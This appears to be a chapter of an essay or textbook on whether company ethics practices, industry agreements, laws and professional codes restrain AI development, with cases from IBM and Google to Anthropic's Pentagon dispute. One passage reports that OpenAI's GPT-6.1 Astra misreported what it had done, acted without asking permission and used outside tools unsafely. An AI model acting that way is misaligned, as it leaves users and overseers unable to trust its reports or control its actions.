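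IBM tried to solve the problem by collecting a large set of faces from Flickr photographs to make its training data more varied. This caused another problem because, although the photographers had allowed reuse, the people in the pictures had not agreed to help train face recognition.

These figures fit Reich's argument that a company's standards achieve little while others carry on as before, but not the stronger claim that society is "no better off". Microsoft's gap fell from 20.8 points to 1.5, which benefited the people whose faces its customers analysed, whatever Amazon did. But darker-skinned women still faced an error rate of 31% wherever a customer had chosen Amazon's product.

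### Do company practices spread?

Reich accepts that company standards can matter if they spread to the rest of the industry or the profession. Two practices from 2019 had very different receptions.

In January 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Each card would describe a model's uses and limits, how its developers had tested it, and how accurate it was for different groups of people. Other organisations took up the idea. Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing AI models, displays the card on each model's main page, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish similar but longer documents with their main models.

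Many developers publish model cards without completing them. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face for *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, although customers need to know a model's limitations and test results to avoid misusing it. This agrees with what Widder and Nafus heard from engineers who treated the cards as paperwork.

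In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). It released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. It planned to release larger versions in stages while watching for misuse, and hoped that other laboratories would begin to discuss when to withhold work.

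Many researchers objected to OpenAI withholding the full GPT-2. Some said OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract publicity. Others complained that outsiders could not check its results or study the risks without the model, and that machine learning had advanced through open publication. The restriction was also easy to get round. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University released a model of about the same size, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

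Much of this is probably because model cards are less of a burden than staged release. A model card takes an afternoon to write, takes nothing away from other researchers and is useful even if nobody else writes one. Staged release withholds something other researchers want, and it fails as soon as one capable group declines to take part. If so, practices that require the least of their adopters will tend to spread most easily, and Reich's hope is least likely to come true for the standards that matter most.

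Restricted access later became common, but for mixed reasons. OpenAI's online interface for GPT-3 let the company block misuse and charge for every request. It is hard to say how much the industry was applying lessons from GPT-2 and how much it was acting out of commercial interest.

Metcalf and colleagues describe a pattern they call "blinkered isomorphism", in which companies watch for public scandals and adopt similar measures to avoid the next one. Companies rarely publish their successes in preventing harm, so others can seldom learn from them, and the whole industry may overlook the same everyday problems.

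### Do they last?

A company can usually drop a practice that it chose to adopt. Google is the best-known example. In 2020 Gebru co-led its Ethical AI team with Mitchell. Gebru had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from web text. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

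Gebru replied with a list of conditions and said that if Google would not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. In December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said the paper had not met the company's standard because it ignored too much relevant research, including work on reducing the harms it described. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its rules by moving files out of the company. Several people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru, who is Black, as proof of the risk that people from marginalised groups take in this work.

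Despite the dispute, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* appeared at an academic conference in March 2021, because Google had no authority over the conference or the outside authors. Model cards also remained in use after Google had parted with both Mitchell and Gebru, because other organisations had adopted the practice and it no longer depended on its inventors keeping their jobs.

Ethics teams are more vulnerable than ethics documents. In November 2022, just after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off nearly all of its machine learning ethics team, which was led by Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in 2022. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later in 2023. In July 2023 OpenAI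 announced a team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned.

The companies denied they were giving up the work. Microsoft said it still had its Office of Responsible AI and had increased the number of people working on these questions in its product teams. Meta said moving its specialists would bring them closer to product development. This argument has some merit because, according to the interviews, product teams hold the power. But a specialist who reports to a product manager would find it hard to stop that manager's launch.

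An organisation can also withdraw the promises it publishes. In June 2018, after a staff protest over a military project, Google promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles still mention human oversight, international law and human rights, but no longer rule out any kind of product. Google could drop the promises without anyone's permission because no contract or law required it to keep them.

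### Anthropic's trust

One response to this weakness is to give some power over the company to people who do not profit from it, as Anthropic, a frontier AI company, has done through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The idea addresses a complaint Metcalf and colleagues heard in interviews, that investors, and boards made up mostly of investors, undermine people who want to put ethics first.

Anthropic described the arrangement when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trust holds a single special share, which lets its trustees elect a majority of the board. The share carries no right to profits and has no expiry date. At the time of the filing, four of the trust's five seats were held by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think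 tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock.

A company owned by the seven founders holds a second special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the choice of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders divide the other 49.9% and, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The founders' share loses its power once the number of founders in their holding company has been below three for 90 days, but the trust would keep its power.

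This protects the company against shareholders replacing the directors because safety is costing them money. It does less about other dangers. The trustees choose directors but do not review models or decide on releases, so their influence depends on whom they choose, what those directors do, and whether the trustees fill all their seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that shortly before the filing the trust was entitled to elect four of seven directors, but one of those four seats was empty. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie.

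Lichtenberg notes that the trust's powers can also be amended, and loops pointed out in early October that the agreement governing the trust was not public, so outsiders could not see what it would take to dissolve it. A company also has reason to listen to a supplier it depends on for computers and credit, whoever elects its board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November.

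The structure will be properly tested only when the trust's directors and the company's commercial interests conflict. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so there has been little time for this to happen under the pressures of a public company.

### The model that OpenAI scrapped

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

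Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarises the reasons OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave the Wall Street Journal for cancelling the release. The model was less inclined than earlier ones to avoid work, but it was worse at telling users truthfully what it had and had not done. It was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and it sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. These faults matter in a model that operates a computer for someone, because the user may not find out about a harmful action until later.

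In this case, staff tested the model, found a problem and stopped the launch, as the fourth step of a company programme intends. The decision also does fairly well when judged by what the company gave up. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, observes that the announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. People may suspect a publicity stunt, as they did with GPT-2, but Jackson points to signs that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

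The decision delayed a product but did not end the line of work, so the sacrifice was limited. OpenAI said it would keep building new versions from the same underlying model while it worked on the faults, and by early December a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available to the public. The delay gave the company time to correct the product, which is much of what one would want from a review.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because a company has a financial interest in having the best model on the market. He adds that OpenAI had failed to keep its own models secure during development, and had apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its AI agents had accessed government medical data. The public, he says, also has to take the company's word that it will correct the faults. Jackson wants governments to have the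 power to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

One of his readers replied that OpenAI made the model, so only OpenAI can decide not to release it. This confuses the power to withhold a model with the power to release one. Under the system Jackson wants, a company could still withhold any model, as a drug company can abandon a medicine that a regulator would have approved, but it could no longer release a model on its own judgement. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a company sometimes uses the power to withhold well. It is much weaker evidence about the power to release, because the public hears about the models a company decides are too dangerous to release but has no independent check on the ones it decides are safe.

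Jackson also worries about OpenAI's competitors, which were not bound by its decision. He writes that Anthropic might take advantage of the delay, and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which were behind, had strong reasons to ignore safety concerns and release their latest models.

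## Does competition stop companies from acting well, and can they agree on common rules?

When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson worried that its competitors would use the delay to get ahead. A company that expects this to happen has a reason to test less and release sooner. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked this out as a general argument while all three were at OpenAI:

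1. Careful development costs time and money. A company has to collect better data, test the system and study its likely effects, and sometimes has to give up a profitable product.
2. The first company to release a new kind of system gains an advantage. It can win customers who later find it troublesome to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before anyone else.
3. A company that cuts its safety work therefore improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's.
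4. The others now have a reason to make the same cuts.
5. They all finish in roughly the places they would have had anyway, but with riskier products.

If the companies themselves would rather have safer products, as Askell and colleagues believe many would, this is a collective action problem.

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, but they don't compete to skip safety trials. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators may not be able to either. Much of the harm also falls on people who bought nothing, such as someone the police arrest after a false face recognition match. Microsoft called for regulation of face recognition partly because a company that pays for safeguards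 may get nothing back for them.

The second step is the most doubtful, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. A company that comes later can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and wait to learn what regulators will require. Some business scholars think these benefits often outweigh those of being first, in which case there is much less reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues therefore present their argument as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. GPT-2 gives some support to the doubts about this step, because two recent graduates reproduced the model six months after OpenAI announced it. But companies may still hurry even when leads are short, because if the competition has no end point and the leaders are close together, each has to keep moving quickly to stay ahead.

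In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). These employees are well placed to know, although it is also convenient for a company's managers to believe that their competitors would not stop.

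Competition can also improve companies' conduct. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii corrected their face-analysis products within months of an audit that compared them by name. There, outsiders could measure the fault and customers could read the scores. The argument that competition stops companies from acting well applies best to faults that nobody outside the company can see before release.

### A worked example

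Suppose two companies, A and B, are building the same kind of system, and each must choose to be careful or fast. The numbers below are invented and represent what each outcome is worth to a company, counting everything it cares about, including profits and reputation. A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

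If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for being fast. So A gets 1 more by going fast, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both go fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a regulator fines any company that goes fast, and the fine costs it 1.5. Going fast is now worth 2.5 against a careful rival and −0.5 against a fast one, while being careful is still worth 3 and 0, so being careful is better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, because a company gains only 1 by going fast. A penalty can work without ruining the company, but the company has to expect it. If the regulator catches only half the offenders, the fine must be above 2.

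A second way out is to make it less profitable to be the only fast company. Remove the fine and lower the 4 to 2.5, perhaps because customers have started to avoid products that their makers rushed. A careful company now does best if its rival is careful too (3 against 2.5), but a fast one still does best if its rival is fast (1 against 0). A's choice depends on what it expects of B. Let *p* be the chance that B is careful:

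- Being careful is worth 3*p* on average.
- Being fast is worth 2.5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which comes to 1 + 1.5*p*.
- Care pays when 3*p* is greater than 1 + 1.5*p*, so when *p* is greater than two thirds.

In this version, two companies can both be careful if they trust each other, but will both go fast if they distrust each other. Neither has a reason to change in either case, so the same industry could settle into either pattern.

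Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the example. *High trust* corresponds to the chance *p*, and the other four determine how high *p* has to be. The table starts from the second version of the game, in which A needs *p* to be above two thirds, and changes one number at a time by a half.

| Factor | What it means | Change in the example | Care now pays if *p* is above |
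|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both gain more when both are careful | 3 becomes 3.5 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | A company loses less by being careful alone | 0 becomes 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | A company gains less by being fast alone | 2.5 becomes 2 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Both do worse when both are fast | 1 becomes 0.5 | 1/2 |

Trust does not help in the first version of the game, because even if A were certain that B would be careful, A would get 4 for going fast and only 3 for being careful too. So if the gain from being the only fast company is large enough, meetings and declarations of goodwill will not help until something reduces that gain.

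The example is heavily simplified. Companies can be more or less careful, and some cut corners without realising it. They also can't always tell what their rivals are doing. On the other hand, real companies face this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can punish the other next time. For this reason, Askell and colleagues think one-round examples are too gloomy, but add that very rapid progress in AI would make the real situation more like a single round.

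The table also leaves out effects on the public. If companies in a price war all stopped, they would be better off and their customers would be worse off. An agreement that solves a collective action problem for companies may therefore be good or bad for everyone else, which is why such agreements are suspect under competition law.

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies:

1. *Correct false beliefs.* Companies may underestimate the risks, or think their interests conflict more than they do. If each knows that the others share its concerns, trust rises.
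2. *Work together on shared problems.* Joint research on safety makes care cheaper for everyone and lets companies see what the others are working on.
3. *Open development to scrutiny.* Companies could explain their release decisions, admit visitors to their laboratories or pay outsiders to find faults. A company can then check that its rivals are keeping their word, and it can open up gradually so that nobody takes a large risk at once.
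4. *Reward high standards and penalise low ones.* This could mean praise and criticism, purchasing decisions, legal penalties or early access to the newest computing equipment.

Companies could agree on a minimum amount of safety work and still compete as hard as before on everything else.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A 2026 dispute shows what can happen when one company refuses and others are available. The facts that follow come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and most were undisputed.

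The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a special version of Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

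On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from military work, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

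Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also said the law on surveillance had not kept up, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

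Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the same day. The German broadcaster DW reported that by May the department had signed up seven companies for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's AI company, xAI) and the start-up Reflection. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, adds an eighth, Oracle.

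At first sight, this is what Reich's argument would predict, since one company held to its standard and others took its place within hours. It is harder to establish whether the others do what Anthropic would not. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a contract clause that permits "all lawful purposes" and stops the model from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control. Anthropic's two exceptions applied to lawful uses as well. The published contract language therefore does not support the claim in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* that OpenAI's conditions were "functionally identical" to the ones the department had rejected.

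OpenAI replies that its safeguards are stronger in practice. It runs the model only on cloud servers, which it says rules out use inside an autonomous weapon, and it keeps its own safety software and security-cleared staff involved. It also says the contract holds the department to current laws and policies even if they later change. The comparison has some merit, because Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions and could not see directly how the department used Claude. On 2 March OpenAI announced an extra clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using data bought by the government, which was one of Amodei's main worries.

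That clause came four days after Anthropic's public refusal. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the refusal improved the terms on which other companies supplied the department, even though the department replaced Anthropic. Outsiders can't say much about the other suppliers because, according to Senator Warren's office, the department has released no meaningful information about the safeguards in their contracts.

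The race model fits this case less well in explaining who made care expensive. In the worked example, a careful company loses customers to a faster one. Losing a $200 million agreement would be a loss of that kind. But Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, and that loss came from a government that went well beyond choosing another supplier. Penalties of this sort are supposed to free companies from the pressure to race, but the government applied this one to the company that held back.

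The courts disagree about whether this was legal. In August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to fear that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three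 major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

The two sides also disagree about which conduct was responsible. The department holds that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use a lawful product, and that a supplier with a veto is a danger. The race model cannot settle this disagreement because it assumes that everyone knows what being careful means.

Anthropic's competitors had an advantage, but OpenAI still told the government that it opposed the designation and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In the model's terms, they were trying to reduce the exposure of a company that holds back alone, perhaps because their own companies might be next.

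### What rivals have promised

AI companies had already been trying to agree on common standards for some years. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum pays for safety research and publishes advice on testing. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This work follows the second and third of Askell and colleagues' strategies fairly closely. The forum does not tell members when they may release a model, and it cannot fine them.

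The broadest agreement dates from May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more signed later. The signatories included American, European, Middle Eastern, Korean and Chinese companies. Each promised to:

- publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025;
- state in it which risks it would consider intolerable;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level.

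In principle, the last promise solves the problem in the worked example, since every signatory agrees to stop at some point. But each company sets its own threshold, judges for itself whether a model has reached it, and faces no stated penalty for continuing past it.

Compliance has been partial. In December 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, compared with 20 signatories. The most prominent American developers were among the 12, so the promise led to frameworks where they mattered most. Some companies were late, including xAI, which published a draft in time for the February summit but missed its own May deadline for the final version and published it in August.

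Google had a framework but was criticised for its reporting. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety information about the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments. It had labelled the March version experimental, and the commitments do not specify whether they apply differently to experimental releases. Askell and colleagues had warned in 2019 that when an agreement is vague, nobody can be sure that a company has broken it, and so nobody knows when to respond.

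An earlier set of promises had similar results. In July 2023 the White House began to collect voluntary commitments from AI companies on matters such as outside testing and security. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just above half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting the model itself from theft. These scores measure disclosure, so a company with good but undisclosed security would also have scored badly.

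Companies have since made their own rules depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the decision. This policy is sensible for a company that fears being the only careful one, but if every developer adopts it, they could all fall to the standard of the least careful.

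Anthropic went further in February 2026, in the same week that it refused the Defense Department, by replacing its 2023 commitment to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had accepted a very large loss to keep its standard in the Defense Department dispute, but it gave up the pause commitment because it expected to fall behind its competitors. One difference is that the first standard ruled out two particular uses, while the pause commitment might have stopped the company from developing its main product.

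Other industries have had mixed success with such agreements. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Scholars generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, probably in part because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can monitor it and impose real sanctions, while Responsible Care had no comparable backing. The promises AI companies made in Seoul resemble Responsible Care.

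### The antitrust obstacle

A stricter agreement might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. The classic example is an agreement to keep prices high, and an agreement to improve products more slowly may harm customers in a similar way.

Good intentions are not much of a defence under US antitrust law when competitors agree to limit competition. The US National Society of Professional Engineers once had a code of ethics that forbade members to compete on price before a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument because an industry may not decide for itself that competition is too dangerous.

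The question became urgent for AI on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down together for safety. Three company heads publicly agreed with the proposals the same day: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani reports that they accuse the companies of making an illegal agreement that will give customers less for their money.

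The subscribers object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

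In the first version of the worked example, the subscribers would accept one company choosing care on its own and getting 0, but not two companies agreeing on care and getting 3 each. They would answer that the 3 is the companies' payoff, and that customers might do better if both went fast. Whether that is true depends on how dangerous the products are, which is what people disagree about. The subscribers also have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Under American law, it is not enough to show that competitors said or did similar things at about the same time.

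Amodei had foreseen the problem. He wrote in the essay that it would help if the government would mediate "or at least enable" talks between the companies, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover discussions of safety. Altman replied that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. Each may be right about a different kind of work. Companies can share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour at little legal risk, and the Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange such information. A joint decision to release models more slowly is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

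In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, published *AI & Antitrust*, which reports the views of antitrust experts. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. The two federal antitrust agencies gave similar guidance in 2014, when they said companies could normally share information about cyberattacks without breaking the law. But in December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which Askell and colleagues had cited as the standard for joint research, leaving companies with less general advice to rely on.

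Companies can learn from guidance what the agencies are likely to do, but guidance does not stop private customers from suing, as the four subscribers did. An exemption would stop such suits, but it could also protect agreements that have little to do with safety.

### What law could add

A law avoids the antitrust problem because companies that obey the same rule have not made an agreement with each other. It can also impose the penalty from the worked example on every company at once, so no company has to go first.

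In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which turns part of the Seoul promise into a legal duty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus on this approach, even though the federal government had turned against state regulation.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

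| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Don Beyer and two others |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, which apply to internal use as well |
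| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

The proposals would change different numbers in the example. The MONITOR Act would license models, rather than the people who build them. This would reduce the advantage of going fast, since a company that rushed its testing could not release the model until the government approved it. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This addresses harm to people who are not customers, who bear much of the damage. The act's evaluators would see how each company actually behaves, and this could give rivals confidence in one another, which voluntary reports have not done.

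The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly addresses speed. The regulator could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or the resources companies put into developing them. This is close to what Amodei asked the companies to do together in his essay, except that the government would set the limit, so there would be no agreement between companies for the subscribers to challenge.

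Hashim and colleagues think this proposal is the strongest, but note that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, though the government could order an emergency halt almost at once. The proposal had one Republican supporter. The FRONTIER Act had several Republican supporters in July, when a press release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), announced the original version, but by December Obernolte had not formally joined the revised one. The White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

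American law would still not cover all of the race. Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can move abroad fairly easily, and that countries may compete to attract them with weaker rules. Regulators also need enough technical knowledge to tell a careful company from a careless one. A government that can block a model also has a lot of power over the company that made it. After the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic, companies may want the law to specify when officials can refuse approval and to let companies challenge a refusal quickly in court.

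## Do codes of ethics change what computing professionals do?

Unlike laws and industry agreements, which bind companies, a professional code of ethics gives individuals duties that they keep when they change jobs. If most developers followed such a code, a company would struggle to find staff willing to cut corners, and a developer who refused would have less reason to expect someone else to do it instead. However, an experiment with the best-known code in computing found no sign that it changed developers' decisions.

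### What the codes require

The ACM (2018) organised its current code into 25 principles in four sections:

- *General ethical principles* (seven), such as avoiding harm, being honest and respecting privacy.
- *Professional responsibilities* (nine), such as evaluating a system's risks and working only within one's competence.
- *Professional leadership principles* (seven), for people who manage, teach or otherwise influence others.
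- *Compliance* (two), which commit members to uphold the code and to treat violations as inconsistent with membership.

The ACM holds that "the public good is always the primary consideration". Members should therefore obey the law and their employer's rules unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. They must report signs of risk in a system, and if their managers do nothing, they may have to blow the whistle. When groups' interests conflict, less advantaged people should get priority. Developers should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, which is arguably true of every frontier model, developers should reassess the system frequently or not deploy it.

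The principles are general by design. The ACM describes its code as a basis for decisions and "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and expects members to use their judgement when several principles apply. A developer whose employer wanted to predict crime from faces would find duties in the code to avoid discrimination and analyse risks, but no rule about that kind of work.

The ACM wrote the code for all computing professionals, including students, but only its members have to commit to it. Under the ACM's procedures as of August 2022, a complaint against a member went through up to five stages:

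1. Someone filed a complaint, usually within 180 days of the alleged violation, that identified the principle and described the facts.
2. The chair of the ACM's ethics committee decided whether to pursue it, and could offer the member a way to settle the matter at once.
3. ACM staff or committee members interviewed the people involved. The chair then decided whether the member had broken the code and recommended a penalty.
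4. A member who disagreed could have a hearing before the ACM's governing council. To impose a penalty, three quarters of all council members had to vote for it in a secret ballot.
5. The member could appeal to the ACM's president. The ACM has since given this job to an appeals committee.

The ACM's penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment or counselling to expulsion. It kept proceedings confidential as far as possible, though it might tell its members the result. It could also decline a complaint if another organisation had a "more substantial interest" in the matter, which might well apply to a complaint about an employer's product.

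Few people use this procedure. In early 2023, an ACM committee reported in Communications of the ACM that the society received five to ten complaints a year under the code, of which two to five were within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate. That is less than one complaint a year for every 10,000 members. So few complaints seem unlikely to reflect all the harmful work in computing, even if members rarely break the code. The ACM also received about 100 complaints a year about plagiarism and other problems with its publications, and could act on about 35. Readers can detect plagiarism by comparing two papers, but there may be no public evidence of a harmful decision inside a company.

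The IEEE's code is much shorter, with ten commitments that fit on a page. Its members also promise to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. According to the *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (IEEE, 2021), people can also file complaints against non-members who take part in IEEE activities. The IEEE bylaws (2022) list censure, suspension, loss of a membership grade and expulsion as sanctions.

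The most detailed of the three is the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society issued in 1999. It has eight principles and 80 clauses. Under the code, software engineers should serve their employer's interests only when this is consistent with the public interest, and should approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. The drafters intended these duties to apply to anyone who claims to be a software engineer, whether or not they have joined a professional society.

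A developer could therefore belong to both societies and have three codes to follow. *Ethical Standards for Information Systems Professionals* (Ribeiro and Varajão, 2022) looked at how computing codes had changed over 30 years and concluded that the field still needed a unified code.

### The experiment

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who received extra credit. A survey company recruited 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

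Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told one randomly assigned group (29 students and 49 professionals) that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. They told the other group (34 students and 56 professionals) only that strong ethical standards were the backbone.

Everyone then read 11 vignettes, or short descriptions of ethical problems at work, in random order. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven came from developers' questions on an internet forum, about topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. The other four came from a 1998 study of business students. The researchers had tested a longer list on nine graduate students and favoured vignettes on which the students disagreed, because a code can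 make little difference when the answer is obvious.

One vignette resembled a dispute between two self-driving car developers, in which Waymo sued Uber after an engineer took Waymo's code home and then left to work for Uber. Participants could either download data to a personal hard drive and continue working at home, or stay longer at work.

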